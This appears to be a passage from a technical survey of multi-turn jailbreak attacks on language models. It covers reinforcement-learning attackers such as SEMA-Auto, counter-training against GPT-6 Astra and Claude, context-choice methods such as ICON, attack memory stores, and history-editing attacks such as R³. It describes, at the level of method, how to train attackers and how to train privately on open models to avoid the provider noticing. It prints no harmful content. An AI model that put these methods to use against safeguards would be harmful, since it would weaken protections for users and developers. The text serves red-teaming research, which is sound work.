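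Together, these query counts and the success rates give a rough number of queries per additional success. For X-Teaming, it was about 120 from the full history, 98 from the best point and 59 from the shortened history. For ActorBreaker, it was about 35 with all three methods. The shortened history therefore made X-Teaming more efficient, while ActorBreaker's extra successes were roughly what one would expect from the extra queries.

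### Finding an attack and repeating it

An early message can add to the context that the target sees and give the attacker information about how the target responds. Replaying only the end of an attack tests whether the attack still works without the earlier context. It doesn't test whether the attacker needed the information, because the wording of the final messages already reflects what the attacker learned from the earlier ones.

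The first detective novel example shows the difference. The tester succeeded only in a second conversation, and the target didn't see the first one while answering, so the attack didn't need it as context. But the tester may have learned from the first conversation that direct questions about the last chapter wouldn't work, and that a question about the detective's methods might. Without that failed attempt, the tester might not have found the two messages that succeeded.

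Wei and colleagues found some support for this in their training experiments. Giving early messages no credit for an attack's final success made the trained attacker worse in four of nine tests.

The effective horizon is also an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible attack. If the last two messages of a five-turn attack reliably succeed in a new conversation, then a two-turn attack exists for that request and target. There may be a shorter one that the method misses, because it only removes messages from the beginning and never rewords the rest. M2S turned many long conversations into one successful message, which suggests that the minimum is often a single turn.

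Knowing that a short attack exists doesn't make it easy to find. An attacker who had the right ending for each of the 111 five-turn attacks could have used about 2.6 turns on average instead of five, and would have avoided the retries and failed plans. But each ending is written for one request and may not work on another target. For a new request, the attacker can reuse only more general knowledge, such as which kinds of conversation the target handles badly.

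## Attackers that learn when to stop

Training an attacker model on many attack conversations can store general knowledge about attacks in its parameters. Four attackers from 2025 and 2026 work this way. SEMA, TROJail and TRACE learn what to write, and SEMA-Auto also learns when to stop.

### Training on whole conversations

All four use reinforcement learning, which improves a model by trial and error. For each request, the attacker model produces several conversations with a target, and a judge scores how each one ended. Training then makes the messages in the better conversations more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. If conversation i earns a reward R_i and the average for the group is R̄, the learning signal is, apart from scaling,

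A_i = R_i − R̄.

Suppose one of four conversations succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Every message in the successful conversation gets a signal of +0.75, even if it was pointless, and every message in the other three gets −0.25, even if it was a good opening that a clumsy later request spoiled. Working out which messages deserve the credit is known as the credit assignment problem.

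Scoring each reply separately doesn't solve the problem, because a message that prepares for a later one gets no reward when it is sent. In *TROJail*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the harmfulness score in successful attacks rises sharply only at the final turn. An attacker trained to maximize the score at every turn would therefore undervalue preparatory messages.

*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the task by using a static attacker, which has to explore only its own messages, not the target's possible replies. SEMA succeeded on an average of 80.1% of AdvBench requests across three targets, compared with 46.2% for the best earlier attack in the same tests.

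SEMA's reward depends partly on whether the target's last reply answers the original request. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions. The target answered all of them, and the success rate was zero.

That reward doesn't favor short plans. In a test with a small attacker model, success rose as the turn limit increased to seven, then fell at ten, perhaps because the model couldn't write good ten-turn plans. The SEMA paper lists as future work attackers that read the target's replies and use fewer turns.

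TROJail reads the target model's replies and adds two reward signals for the turns before the last. One lowers the reward for messages that trigger a refusal, and the other raises it when the replies move closer to the subject of the request. Xiong and colleagues based the first signal on an experiment that inserted extra messages into existing attacks. Moderately harmful messages raised the average final score, but very harmful ones lowered it well below its original level. Against Gemma 2, a small Google model, rewarding only the outcome gave a success rate of 65.4% with three runs per request. Adding the refusal signal raised this to 75.5%, and using both signals raised it to 77.8%.

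TRACE, the attacker He and colleagues built in *Not All Turns Matter*, divides credit or blame for the outcome among the turns. In a successful conversation, it uses the removal test described earlier and gives a turn more credit the further the final score drops without it. In a failed conversation, it gives a message more blame if it strayed from the subject, or if it was unusually harmful or mild compared with messages at the same stage of successful attacks on the same target.

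In tests on three target models and three benchmarks, He and colleagues measured an average success rate of 72.4% when every turn received equal credit for the outcome. Giving turns different amounts of credit in successful conversations raised the rate to 77.5%, and the full method reached 85.0%. TROJail scored 70.0% in the same tests, slightly below the equal-credit version, although Xiong and colleagues had found that TROJail's extra signals helped.

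Better credit assignment didn't always shorten the attack. Attacks averaged 2.77 turns with equal credit, 2.65 with divided credit for successes, and 3.18 with the full method, which succeeded most often but spends longer preparing the harmful request. If those averages cover the same runs as the success rates, the three versions needed about 3.8, 3.4 and 3.7 turns per success.

TROJail and TRACE both rely on an in-loop judge to end the conversation. They can finish quickly, but the attacker hasn't learned to recognize success.

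### Why simple training fails

SEMA-Auto is an autonomous attacker that decides after each reply whether to stop. When Feng and colleagues trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning, it ended up either always stopping after one message or always continuing to the turn limit. They call this "decision collapse". It happened within the first one or two training updates, and the attacker never recovered. Two training runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed in opposite directions.

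Part of the cause is that the untrained model can't reliably tell success from failure. It stopped after 35.0% of outright refusals and continued after 56.9% of replies that fulfilled the request but included a disclaimer. Swapping the order of the two options in its instructions changed the share of turns on which it stopped from 3.9% to 44%. If the model barely distinguishes a refusal from an answer, training it to stop after an answer also makes it more likely to stop after a refusal.

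The comparison within each group then makes the collapse permanent. Once the attacker never stops, every conversation in the group gets zero bonus for stopping at the right time, so the bonus has no effect on the learning signal.

A penalty on turns seems like an obvious cure, but it has the same weakness. Let S_i be the success score of a conversation, T_i its number of turns, and c the cost of each turn. The reward is S_i − c·T_i, and the learning signal becomes

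A_i = (S_i − S̄) − c·(T_i − T̄),

where S̄ and T̄ are the group averages. If every conversation runs to the limit, T_i equals T̄ and the penalty disappears, however large c is. The same happens if every conversation stops after one turn.

As long as conversation lengths still vary, the penalty favors shorter conversations whether or not they succeed. Among failed conversations, the one where the attacker gave up earliest gets the best score. Most conversations against a resistant target fail, so the attacker mainly learns to give up early.

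Feng and colleagues tried the turn penalty on two attacker models that had already had some preparatory training. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct decisions after a success and the share after a failure. A model that always makes the same choice scores 50%. With the penalty, one model reached 72% and the other scored exactly 50%. The second model's attack success rate was also 24.4 percentage points lower than with SEMA-Auto's full training.

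Feng and colleagues cite similar failures outside jailbreaking, in models that learn whether to reason at length before answering and in search agents that learn whether to search again.

### Separating the decision from the attack

Whether the attacker should stop depends on the target's latest reply, not on how well other conversations went. Each decision therefore has a right answer, and Feng and colleagues train the decision separately from the messages. The attacker first learns from example conversations in which the correct decision is marked. During reinforcement learning, the reward still shapes the messages, while a second signal trains the attacker to make the correct decision. This second signal can restore a choice that the attacker has stopped making, which a reward can't do.

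As the weight of this second signal increased, balanced accuracy rose from 60% to 92%. Every version with the signal also had a higher attack success rate than the version without it, presumably because an attacker that recognizes a partial answer makes better use of the next turn.

SEMA-Auto still uses a judge, but only in training. A separate language model scores the target's replies to determine which decision was correct, so SEMA-Auto learns that model's standard, including any systematic errors. Because no judge runs during the attack, SEMA-Auto avoids the extra model calls and inflated success rates of an in-loop judge.

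SEMA-Auto still sometimes stops at the wrong turn. Of its HarmBench runs that succeeded at some turn, 7.8% to 13.4%, depending on the judge, ended on a reply that didn't count as a success. The range was 20.3% to 30.8% for SEMA and 6.1% to 8.4% for TRACE with its in-loop judge.

### Fewer turns and more successes

The clearest comparison is on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open-weight model from 2026 that none of the attackers had trained against. The table gives AdvBench results for SEMA-Auto and for its best static and best interactive rivals.

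| Attack | ASR | Mean turns | Turns per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA-Auto | 76.0% | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| SEMA | 54.8% | 7.0 (fixed) | 12.8 |
| X-Teaming | 43.8% | 3.7 | 8.4 |

The averages include failed runs. SEMA-Auto never deletes a message, so its number of turns equals its number of queries. X-Teaming's average counts only the turns left in the final conversation, so it may leave out messages that X-Teaming rewrote.

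The advantage is smaller against Llama-3.1-8B, the target used in training. SEMA succeeded on 79.0% of AdvBench requests in seven turns, and SEMA-Auto on 77.5% in 3.0 turns. Reading the replies seems to help most when the target behaves differently from the one the attacker trained on.

SEMA-Auto's successful runs had a median of two turns on both AdvBench and HarmBench. Failed runs averaged 5.5 turns on AdvBench and 7.6 on HarmBench, where most reached the limit of ten. The lower AdvBench average means that many failed runs there ended early, when the attacker either mistook an inadequate reply for a success or applied a looser standard than the final judge.

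The median of two also depends on which requests succeed. Requests that worked against all six targets in one comparison took 2.4 turns on average, while the HarmBench requests that worked against the fewest targets took 3.7. The average length of a run ranged from 2.7 turns against a small Qwen model to 6.3 against Gemini 3.5 Flash. Xiong and colleagues found that TROJail also took more turns on requests on which more of the other attacks had failed.

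### Results on frontier models

Feng and colleagues also tested four models with stronger safety training: GPT-oss-120B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra. Attacks that don't train the attacker model did badly on most of them. On GPT-6 Astra, none of the eight such attacks tested succeeded on more than 6.3% of requests, on either benchmark or with either of two judges.

The researchers then trained SEMA, TRACE and SEMA-Auto separately against each of the four models, a process they call counter-training. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge.

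| Target | Best untrained attack | SEMA-Auto, trained on Llama-3.1-8B | TRACE, counter-trained | SEMA, counter-trained | SEMA-Auto, counter-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 47.2% | 10.1% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 2.5% | 27.7% | 54.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 7.5% | 39.0% | 40.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.3% | Not reported | 3.8% | 26.4% | 38.4% |

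When SEMA-Auto was trained only on Llama-3.1-8B and then used against other models, it did worse than the best untrained attack on all three targets for which there is a figure.

On GPT-6 Astra, the counter-trained SEMA-Auto had success rates of 63.1% on AdvBench and 38.4% on HarmBench when HarmBench's classifier judged both. With a stricter judge based on GPT-4o mini, the rates were 61.0% and 18.9%. Most of the AdvBench requests were also part of the training, so familiarity may explain some of why the rates were lower on HarmBench.

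Most of the improvement over untrained attacks on GPT-6 Astra came from practice against the target, rather than from the ability to read replies and stop. The static SEMA, which does neither, reached 59.8% on AdvBench after counter-training, only about six requests out of 520 behind SEMA-Auto. On HarmBench, SEMA-Auto led by 19 requests out of 159 with HarmBench's classifier but by only two with the stricter judge.

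Training didn't help every attacker, however. After training against GPT-6 Astra, TRACE reached success rates of only 4.2% on AdvBench and 3.8% on HarmBench. This may be because nearly all its early attempts failed. When every conversation in a group gets about the same score, the attacker learns little from comparing them.

Repeated runs raise the success rates further. With ten runs per request, SEMA-Auto succeeded on 74.2% of HarmBench requests against GPT-6 Astra and 91.8% against GPT-5.4, again according to HarmBench's classifier.

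In the timing test on GPT-oss-120B described earlier, SEMA-Auto averaged 3.5 turns and finished all 159 requests in 30.9 minutes. That is about 4.3 turns and 15 seconds per success, compared with 12 turns and 1.7 minutes for Crescendo. These figures don't include training.

### The access that training requires

Counter-training assumes that the attacker can converse with the target many times before the actual attack. The researchers did this through the APIs of GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Their settings imply tens of thousands of training conversations with each target, all about harmful requests. If the trained attacker then tried each of the 159 HarmBench requests only once against GPT-6 Astra, each success would have taken hundreds of training conversations. Using the trained attacker many times could reduce the number of training conversations per success.

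Training also requires a model to score the replies and a moderate amount of computing hardware. The runs against Llama-3.1-8B took about two hours on eight data-center GPUs. A closed model's provider is a more serious obstacle, because it could notice so many harmful requests and close the account before training finished. An attacker can avoid this with an open-weight model by running it privately.

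An attacker could avoid the provider by training on open models and hoping that the skill transfers. Xiong and colleagues found that this works better when the training target is more resistant. TROJail's success rate on other models averaged 84.6% after training against Gemma 2, but 55.9% after training against Mistral-7B, which is easier to jailbreak. TRACE, which He and colleagues trained on two open models at once, succeeded on 96.7% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o with five runs per request.

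Those targets were older, and the table above shows much weaker transfer to newer ones. But the attacker in that test was trained only against Llama-3.1-8B, so one trained against a more resistant open model, such as GPT-oss-120B, might transfer better.

### Attack length and the standard of success

SEMA-Auto learns to stop when a reply's score reaches a threshold that its developers choose. Suppose the replies in a conversation would score 0.75, 0.85 and 0.96. With the same target and messages, the attack would stop after one turn at a threshold of 0.7, two turns at 0.8, and three turns at 0.95.

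The threshold affects what the attacker learns as well as when it stops. Feng and colleagues trained five versions of the attacker with thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The version trained with a threshold of 0.7 learned to attack in 1.02 turns on average, compared with 2.47 turns at 0.95. A short attack may therefore reflect a lower standard of success rather than greater skill.

All five versions finished with an average score between 0.919 and 0.937, so the one-turn attacks scored nearly as well as the longer ones, and the stricter threshold mostly added turns. But an average can hide differences in how many replies pass a strict cut-off. The scores also come from validation during training, so they don't show whether one-turn attacks would work as well on more resistant models.

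The standard for a successful jailbreak matters even more for models that give partial answers instead of refusing. In a published example, SEMA-Auto stopped after three turns with GPT-6 Astra, and all three judges counted the last reply as a jailbreak. GPT-6 Astra had described its first two replies as high-level or non-operational, and the visible part of the third is a bulleted list of general tactics. The paper prints only the beginning and end of each reply, so readers can't tell how much usable detail the third one contained. If it contained little, then under a stricter standard the attack would have needed more turns or failed.

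## Weak contexts and how attacks store knowledge of them

Trained attackers store what they have learned in their weights, where nobody can read it or correct one item without more training. Other attacks keep written records, many of which concern context, the kind of conversation in which the attacker places a request, such as fiction or research. A context is weak if a given model refuses less reliably in it than in others. Seeding means starting an attack from knowledge gathered earlier about weak contexts or past successes.

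In the first detective novel example, if discussing the detective's methods also led the model to reveal the endings of other novels, the tester could start with that topic next time and skip the failed conversation. That only helps if the model has weak contexts and they last long enough for the tester to use them again.

### Why refusal might vary with context

Nihal, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking*, suggest two reasons. The first is a gap in the safety data. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from text of almost every kind. Safety data consist mostly of direct harmful requests. If P is the set of conversation structures in the pretraining text and S is the set in the safety data, weak contexts should lie in

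P \ S,

which means the structures in P that are missing from S. The model can carry on such a conversation fluently but has had little practice at refusing within it. This fits the finding from *WildTeaming at Scale* that refusal learned from direct requests carries over poorly to disguised ones.

The second reason is that text about a topic appears more often in some settings than in others, and the model learns to associate the topic with those settings. Discussions of how a novel ends are common in reviews and literature classes, for instance, so a question about the ending may look more ordinary there than in a chat with a bookshop's assistant. Lin and colleagues develop this idea in ICON and call it "intent-context coupling". They propose that when a request fits its setting, the model gives more weight to coherence and helpfulness, and less to caution.

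If only the gap matters, a context missing from the safety data should be weak for every kind of request, so an attacker would need only one good context. If association matters, the best context changes with the kind of request, so the attacker needs a record of which context works best for each kind.

Both are hypotheses. Neither team compared a model's refusals with its training data, which most developers keep private. Another possible explanation is that the attacker model writes better messages in some settings. The setting can also change what the target has to provide. A scene in a story needs less detail than a set of instructions, so the judge may be scoring different kinds of answer.

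The best evidence for the gap comes from an experiment in which Nihal and colleagues trained three open models to resist one kind of conversation at a time. With the most targeted of their three methods, the attack's success rate fell by 15 to 32 percentage points more for that kind of conversation than for the others. Refusal training in one context therefore protects mainly that context. The experiment doesn't show that missing data caused the original weaknesses.

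### ICON's preliminary study

Lin and colleagues tested their hypothesis before building ICON. They picked five categories of harmful request at random and took ten requests in each category from JailbreakRadar. They wrote each request into five contexts by hand, which gave 250 prompts. The target was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4o scored the replies with StrongREJECT.

The scores varied sharply. One context scored highest of the five in one category and lowest in another, and no context came first in every category. Lin and colleagues conclude that a fitting context relaxes the model's safety constraints, and that an attack relying on a single context or a random one is likely to fail.

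The way they present the scores makes the differences look larger than they may be. They rescaled the scores within each category, using

z = 100 × (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where s is the average score in one context, and "lowest" and "highest" refer to the five contexts in that category. The worst context always gets 0 and the best always gets 100. Raw averages of 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44 become 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and so do averages of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Lin and colleagues describe one combination that scored 0 as a complete failure, but a rescaled 0 means only that the other four contexts did better.

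Ten requests per category is also a small sample. If context made no difference, and each reply independently had a 30% chance of complete success and otherwise scored zero, the best and worst of the five contexts would still differ by about a third of the full scale on average. Rescaling would then stretch that gap to run from 0 to 100. The real noise is probably smaller, because the same ten requests appear in every context and some are harder than others in all of them, but it could still account for much of the pattern.

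Chance could easily produce the second finding as well. If luck alone decided which context ranked first in each category, the same context would rank first in all five categories in only one of every 625 studies, on average. The absence of a universal context is therefore expected whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Lin and colleagues use the study to choose a starting point for an attack, which is reasonable, but it is weak evidence that particular kinds of request work best in particular contexts. Raw scores, several runs of each prompt and a second target model would make the evidence much stronger.

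### How ICON chooses a context

ICON first has a language model sort the request into one of ten types. A second step, the router, chooses a context:

c = R(y, K, F),

where y is the type of request, K is the knowledge from the preliminary study, and F is a record of contexts that have already failed on this request. At the start F is empty, so the choice depends on K alone. ICON then writes a three-turn conversation in which the opening messages establish the context and the last one makes the request.

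If the target refuses or gives a vague answer, ICON keeps the opening messages and rewords the last one, up to three times. If that doesn't work, it adds the context to F with an explanation of the failure, and the router picks a different context. ICON switches only once, so it tries at most two contexts per request.

The attack's stored knowledge comes from a preliminary study of five types of request, but its router handles ten. For the other five, the router, which is a language model, has to extrapolate or rely on its own general knowledge. Lin and colleagues also apply what they learned from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to eight different targets. If weak contexts differ between models, some of that knowledge will be wrong for some of those targets from the start.

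### A larger test on twelve models

ICON's hypothesis builds on a larger study by Nihal and colleagues. Their attack, PE-CoA, adds five conversation patterns to Chain of Attack, the method that measures whether each reply moves closer to the original request. The patterns are much like ICON's contexts, but each also has a series of stages. Nihal and colleagues ran 300 requests, 30 in each of ten categories, against 12 models. They tried each pattern once per request, with a limit of four turns.

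The models differed in how vulnerable they were and in which pattern worked best. The best single pattern succeeded on 36.7% of requests against Claude 3 Haiku and 95.3% against Mistral-7B. Each of the five patterns worked best against at least one model, so an attacker couldn't assume that the best pattern for one model would be the best for another.

The rankings differed between sets of requests, though. Nihal and colleagues also ran a separate set of 50 especially toxic requests, and for at least three models the best pattern on that set was not the best on the larger set of 300. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best pattern on the 300 requests was 16 percentage points behind another on the 50. The mix of requests may explain the change, which would support the idea that the best context depends on the request. Chance may also explain some of it, since 16 points on a set of 50 is only eight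 requests.

Nihal and colleagues ran significance tests to rule out chance, but the examples they highlight don't rule it out. In one category, two patterns succeeded against Claude 3 Haiku about 60% and 40% of the time, with a stated margin of error of six points. A margin that small would require about 250 requests. Each category has 30, so the margin should be about 18 points, and the difference between the two patterns is only six requests. There are also 1,200 such comparisons across 12 models, ten categories and ten possible pairs of patterns, so dozens could pass a 5% significance test by chance.

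Another example compares one pattern's success rate in two categories, 93.3% and 56.7%. The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that a different context would have helped, because requests in the second category may just be harder.

They also argue that the patterns complement one another, because at least one of the five succeeded on 75.0% of requests against Claude 3 Haiku, about twice the 36.7% rate of the best pattern alone. But repeating a single attack also raises the success rate. Five independent tries, each with a 36.7% chance, would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. The other four patterns had lower rates, so 90% is too high a benchmark, but five tries could reach 75.0% even if the patterns weren't complementary. The comparison lacks a control that runs the best pattern five times. In the MT-JailBench tests described earlier, repeating one fixed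 strategy could do about as well as using several.

A study of a different attack found more overlap between models. In *RedAgent*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted 290 successful jailbreaks of six models by strategy. One strategy was the most common for most of the models and accounted for 58.7% of the successes against a version of GPT-4. The models differed more in which of the remaining strategies worked. These figures are shares of successes, not success rates. The attack chose its own strategies and learned from what had worked before, so a strategy could become common partly because the attack kept choosing it.

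The evidence from Nihal and colleagues makes it likely that some models have weak contexts, at least in the sense that some ways of approaching them work better than others. It is much less certain that each type of request has its own weak context. A better test would run every request several times in every context, then check whether results vary more between contexts than between repeats of the same request in the same context.

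### What attacks store

A map like ICON's is the smallest store, with one recommended context for each type of request. The attack classifies a request to look up its context. The map doesn't include instructions for carrying out the attack in that context, so a language model has to write each conversation from scratch.

Strategy libraries hold more detail. AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-turn attack from 2024, writes descriptions of strategies that have worked and looks for useful ones by comparing the target's latest reply with past replies. *PLAGUE* (2025) reports that this search rarely retrieved anything in practice, and that only the strategies people had written beforehand seemed to make a clear difference. Both observations come from the developers of a competing attack, but they illustrate a real difficulty with searching by reply, since refusals of unrelated requests may read the same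 and answers to similar requests may read differently.

GALA, the attack in *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), stores a set of tactics and a written guide to which tactics suit which types of goal. It starts with six tactics that people had identified. After each success, it revises the guide and may add a new tactic. It keeps advice about phrasing only for further attempts at the same goal, because Chen and colleagues expect that long-term memory of specific wording would overfit to past cases.

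Other attacks store past successes directly. RedAgent labels each success with the scenario, the strategy and the parts of the message that seemed to matter, and a planning model looks up similar cases when it receives a new goal. RedAgent is mainly a single-turn attack, but a multi-turn attack could use the same kind of memory.

The attack in *PLAGUE*, which has the same name, is multi-turn and goes further by saving the exact questions that led to each success. It finds relevant cases by comparing goals. A language model turns each goal into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the attack measures how close two embeddings a and b are by their cosine similarity,

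(a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. PLAGUE gives its planner up to two past successes whose goals are similar enough to the new one. If it finds fewer than two, it adds one at random. This method assumes that similar plans work for similar goals. That assumption is close to the coupling hypothesis, but the method doesn't require anyone to define the contexts beforehand.

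The system in *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a library of attacks and records how often it has used each combination of attacks, how often the combination succeeded and how many queries it took. A language model reads these figures and the new request, then picks a combination.

Mastermind, the attack in *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, builds its store by attacking a different model, an open Llama model, with 200 practice requests that are separate from the ones used for testing. It revises its plan after each failure. When an attack succeeds, a language model writes a general description of why it worked, leaving out the subject of the request. Mastermind then groups similar descriptions and merges duplicates until the number of descriptions stops changing.

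For a new request, Mastermind finds similar practice requests and starts with the strategies that worked on them. If the first plan fails, it mixes and alters the combinations that scored highest. Retrieval matters because a store of N strategies allows 2^N combinations, about a billion when N is 30.

As with trained attackers, practicing on an open model hides the failed attempts from the target's provider, but it helps only if the target has similar weaknesses.

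Hao, Li and colleagues, in *CHASE*, store whole conversations from a model that is easier to jailbreak than the target.

The table compares these stores with the weights of a trained attacker such as SEMA-Auto.

| Form | Example | What it keeps | How the attack retrieves it | When it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | ICON | A context for each type of request | By classifying the request | The target's weak contexts change |
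| Strategy library | AutoDAN-Turbo, GALA | Descriptions of strategies; GALA adds a guide to their use | By similar replies, or by type of goal | The target learns to resist the strategies |
| Past successes | RedAgent, PLAGUE | Labeled cases or exact questions | By similar goals | The target learns to resist those cases |
| Statistics | AutoRedTeamer | Success rates, costs and usage | A model reads the figures | Old results outweigh recent ones |
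| Knowledge repository | Mastermind | General strategies from a practice model | By similar requests, then by search | The target stops resembling the practice model |
| Conversation histories | CHASE | Conversations from a weaker model | By request | The target stops being swayed by them |
| Trained weights | SEMA-Auto | Habits learned over many conversations | Automatically | The target differs from the one in training |

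### How stored knowledge goes out of date

A more specific record saves an attacker more work, but it is also easier for a developer to make useless. Exact wording can fail as soon as the developer trains the model on it, while a general strategy may still work in a different form. Xu and colleagues observed something like this with GPTFuzzer, an attack that makes small changes to human-written templates. It worked quickly on models whose developers hadn't patched those templates, but failed on every request against Claude. They expect abstract strategies to be harder to patch, although they didn't test the same model across successive updates.

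A map of a model's weak contexts might remain useful for later versions if they inherit the same weaknesses. Nihal and colleagues found very similar profiles within the Gemini and GPT families in the categories they compared, which they attribute to shared methods and data. But a different pattern worked best against each of the three Gemini models. The profiles may have been so flat that small differences determined which pattern worked best, in which case a map of that family would last but not be very useful. In the Llama family, the newer model was more vulnerable than its predecessors.

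AutoRedTeamer tries to keep its library current by adding attacks from recent research. One of its agents searches for papers from the past year, rates them for novelty and reported performance, writes code for the promising attacks and tests each on part of HarmBench before adding it. This process reveals little about whether older attacks still work, so the system relies on its statistics for that, updating them with use. Developers can read the same papers, so a published attack may already be getting less effective by the time the agent adds it.

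A more basic problem is that success rates can't be calculated from a store that keeps only successes. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts in context A and 5 of 10 in context B. The success rate is 20% in A and 50% in B, but the store contains four times as many examples of A. If B then stops working, its five old successes remain and the new failures aren't recorded. RedAgent and PLAGUE both keep only successes in their long-term memories. AutoRedTeamer avoids the problem because it also counts how often it has used each attack.

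The store can also contain mistaken verdicts. In GALA, the attacker model decides whether an attempt has succeeded and learns from that decision. If it mistakes a vague answer for a success, it may recommend the same tactic for later goals, so one judging error can affect many results.

### Memory within a single run

All the stores described so far carry knowledge from one request to another. An attack can also learn from the target's refusals within a run. R³, the attack Novikova and colleagues built in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, is designed around this kind of memory.

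R³ gives the attacker and the target different records of the conversation, whereas most multi-turn attackers work from the same conversation that the target sees. A judge gives each reply a risk score from 0 to 100 and determines whether the attack has succeeded. If the score isn't higher than the best so far, R³ deletes the message and the reply from the target's history. A separate language model then updates a short summary of what the attacker tried, why it failed and which directions remain open. The attacker writes its next message from this summary instead of the full transcript.

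Novikova and colleagues call this asymmetric memory. The attacker still benefits from the target's earlier refusal, but the target never sees that refusal, which might have made it more likely to refuse again. In their ablation, most of R³'s advantage came from remembering the rejected turns. The method requires that the attacker can edit the conversation history, which many APIs allow.

Crescendo already keeps refused questions in the attacker's log. R³ also records the reasons for failure, and it rejects replies that make no progress even if they aren't refusals. R³ rejected about half of all turns, and only 15% to 21% of rejections led directly to an accepted turn. In 68% to 94% of conversations longer than one turn, it used up all its retries, after which it accepts turns even without a higher score.

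The strict rule can also stall the attack. Once a reply scores above 80 without counting as a success, almost no later reply can beat it, so R³ uses its remaining retries on messages it then rejects. Only 8.7% of the conversations that reached this point succeeded, compared with 18.8% of those whose best score was between 40 and 60. The score showed whether the target had begun to engage with the request, but not how close the attack was to succeeding.

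The summary can also drift from the original request. In some failed attacks where the attacker kept changing the subject, the summary preserved the latest progress and recorded the new subject as the productive direction.

Memory within a run is unlikely to become outdated, because it describes the target's current behavior. But the attacker has to use queries to build it, and R³ starts each run with no such memory. An attack can combine both kinds of memory. RedAgent has a short-term memory of its last few attempts as well as a long-term one, and ICON's record of failed contexts lets it correct a bad first choice.

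### How accurate a prior has to be

A simple model gives the value of knowing where to start. Suppose that exactly one of five contexts works for a request, that the attack always succeeds in that context, and that the attacker never tries a context twice. In random order, the right context is equally likely to come first, second, third, fourth or fifth, so the average number of tries is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3.0.

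Now suppose the attacker has a prior, a best guess from stored knowledge, that is right with probability q. If the guess is right, the attack takes one try. If it is wrong, the attacker has wasted one try and searches the other four contexts at random, which takes 2.5 more on average. The expected number of tries is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.5 = 3.5 − 2.5q.

A prior that is right 60% of the time needs 2.0 tries on average. A stale one that is right only 10% of the time needs 3.25, which is worse than having no prior. A prior stops helping when its accuracy falls to that of a random guess, which is 20% here and 1/n with n contexts.

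The table also gives the number of queries, assuming each context takes a three-turn conversation with no retries, and the chance of success for an attack that, like ICON, tries only two contexts.

| Starting point | Average contexts tried | Average queries | Success within two contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 3.0 | 9.0 | 40% |
| Prior right 60% of the time | 2.0 | 6.0 | 70% |
| Prior right 20% of the time | 3.0 | 9.0 | 40% |
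| Prior right 10% of the time | 3.25 | 9.75 | 32.5% |

With five contexts to choose from, a perfect prior saves an attacker two tries, while one that is always wrong adds only half a try. The attacker therefore risks little by using a doubtful prior, as long as it moves on quickly when the first context fails.

An attack can waste more attempts if it relies too heavily on the prior. If it makes two attempts in the recommended context before moving on, and the second never helps, a wrong prior leads to 4.5 tries in total on average. The expected number of tries becomes 4.5 − 3.5q, so the prior has to be right 43% of the time to break even. ICON rewords its last message up to three times before it switches context, so a bad first choice can waste several attempts unless the rewording also helps.

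The benefit is probably smaller than the model predicts for easy targets, where more than one context works. If three of the five contexts work, trying them in random order takes 1.5 tries on average, so a perfect prior can save at most half a try. Results from Nihal and colleagues suggest that choosing a pattern for each request could add less than five percentage points against Mistral-7B, where using the single best pattern for every request already succeeded 95.3% of the time. Against Claude 3 Haiku, it could add up to 38 points, although some of that gap reflects the extra tries. If no context works, the prior makes no difference.

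An attacker that records failures can quickly notice a stale prior. If the prior were still right 60% of the time, it would be wrong on five requests in a row only about 1% of the time. If its accuracy had dropped to 10%, it would be wrong on all five 59% of the time. Five failures in a row are therefore a good reason to return to random order or test the contexts again.

Gathering the knowledge also takes queries: ICON's preliminary study used 250 prompts. In the model above, a prior that is right 60% of the time saves three queries per request, so the savings would exceed the prompts used in a study of that size after 84 requests, if the map stayed accurate that long.

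Seeding saves queries in this model by reducing the number of failed conversations. The successful conversation has three turns whether the attacker finds the right context on the first try or the fifth.

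## What seeding changes in the results

Good advance knowledge could make the first conversation succeed more often, reduce the queries needed per success, or increase the number of requests on which the attack eventually succeeds. These effects don't have to occur together. In the five-context model described earlier, a prior that is right 60% of the time triples the chance of success in the first context and saves one try on average. But an attacker who can try all five contexts succeeds on every request with or without the prior. The prior raises final success only if the attacker might have to stop sooner, for example after two contexts.

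Real attacks may not follow this model, because stored knowledge can include tactics that the attacker model would never generate, however long it searched. Most published tests focus on the final success rate, which makes it hard to tell whether seeding provides a better starting point or a wider choice of attacks.

### ICON's efficiency curve

The most striking speed results come from ICON, which uses a map to choose a context for each request. In Lin and colleagues' plot of cumulative success against number of queries, ICON reached 73% within five queries and leveled off at 97% soon afterward, while ActorAttack needed nearly 70 queries to reach 85%. These final rates match the two attacks' results on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used to build the map, so the plot probably shows how the map performs under favorable conditions.

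Lin and colleagues credit the difference mainly to the choice of context, but the curve compares two complete attacks that differ in much more than that. ICON's request for the answer comes in its third message, while ActorAttack's conversations have up to five. An attack with a three-turn plan would have an early lead even with randomly chosen contexts.

ICON also writes its contexts in the style of authoritative documents, which requires no knowledge of which context suits which request. On Gemini 3 Pro, the first conversation succeeded on 50.0% of requests with this style and 25.5% without it.

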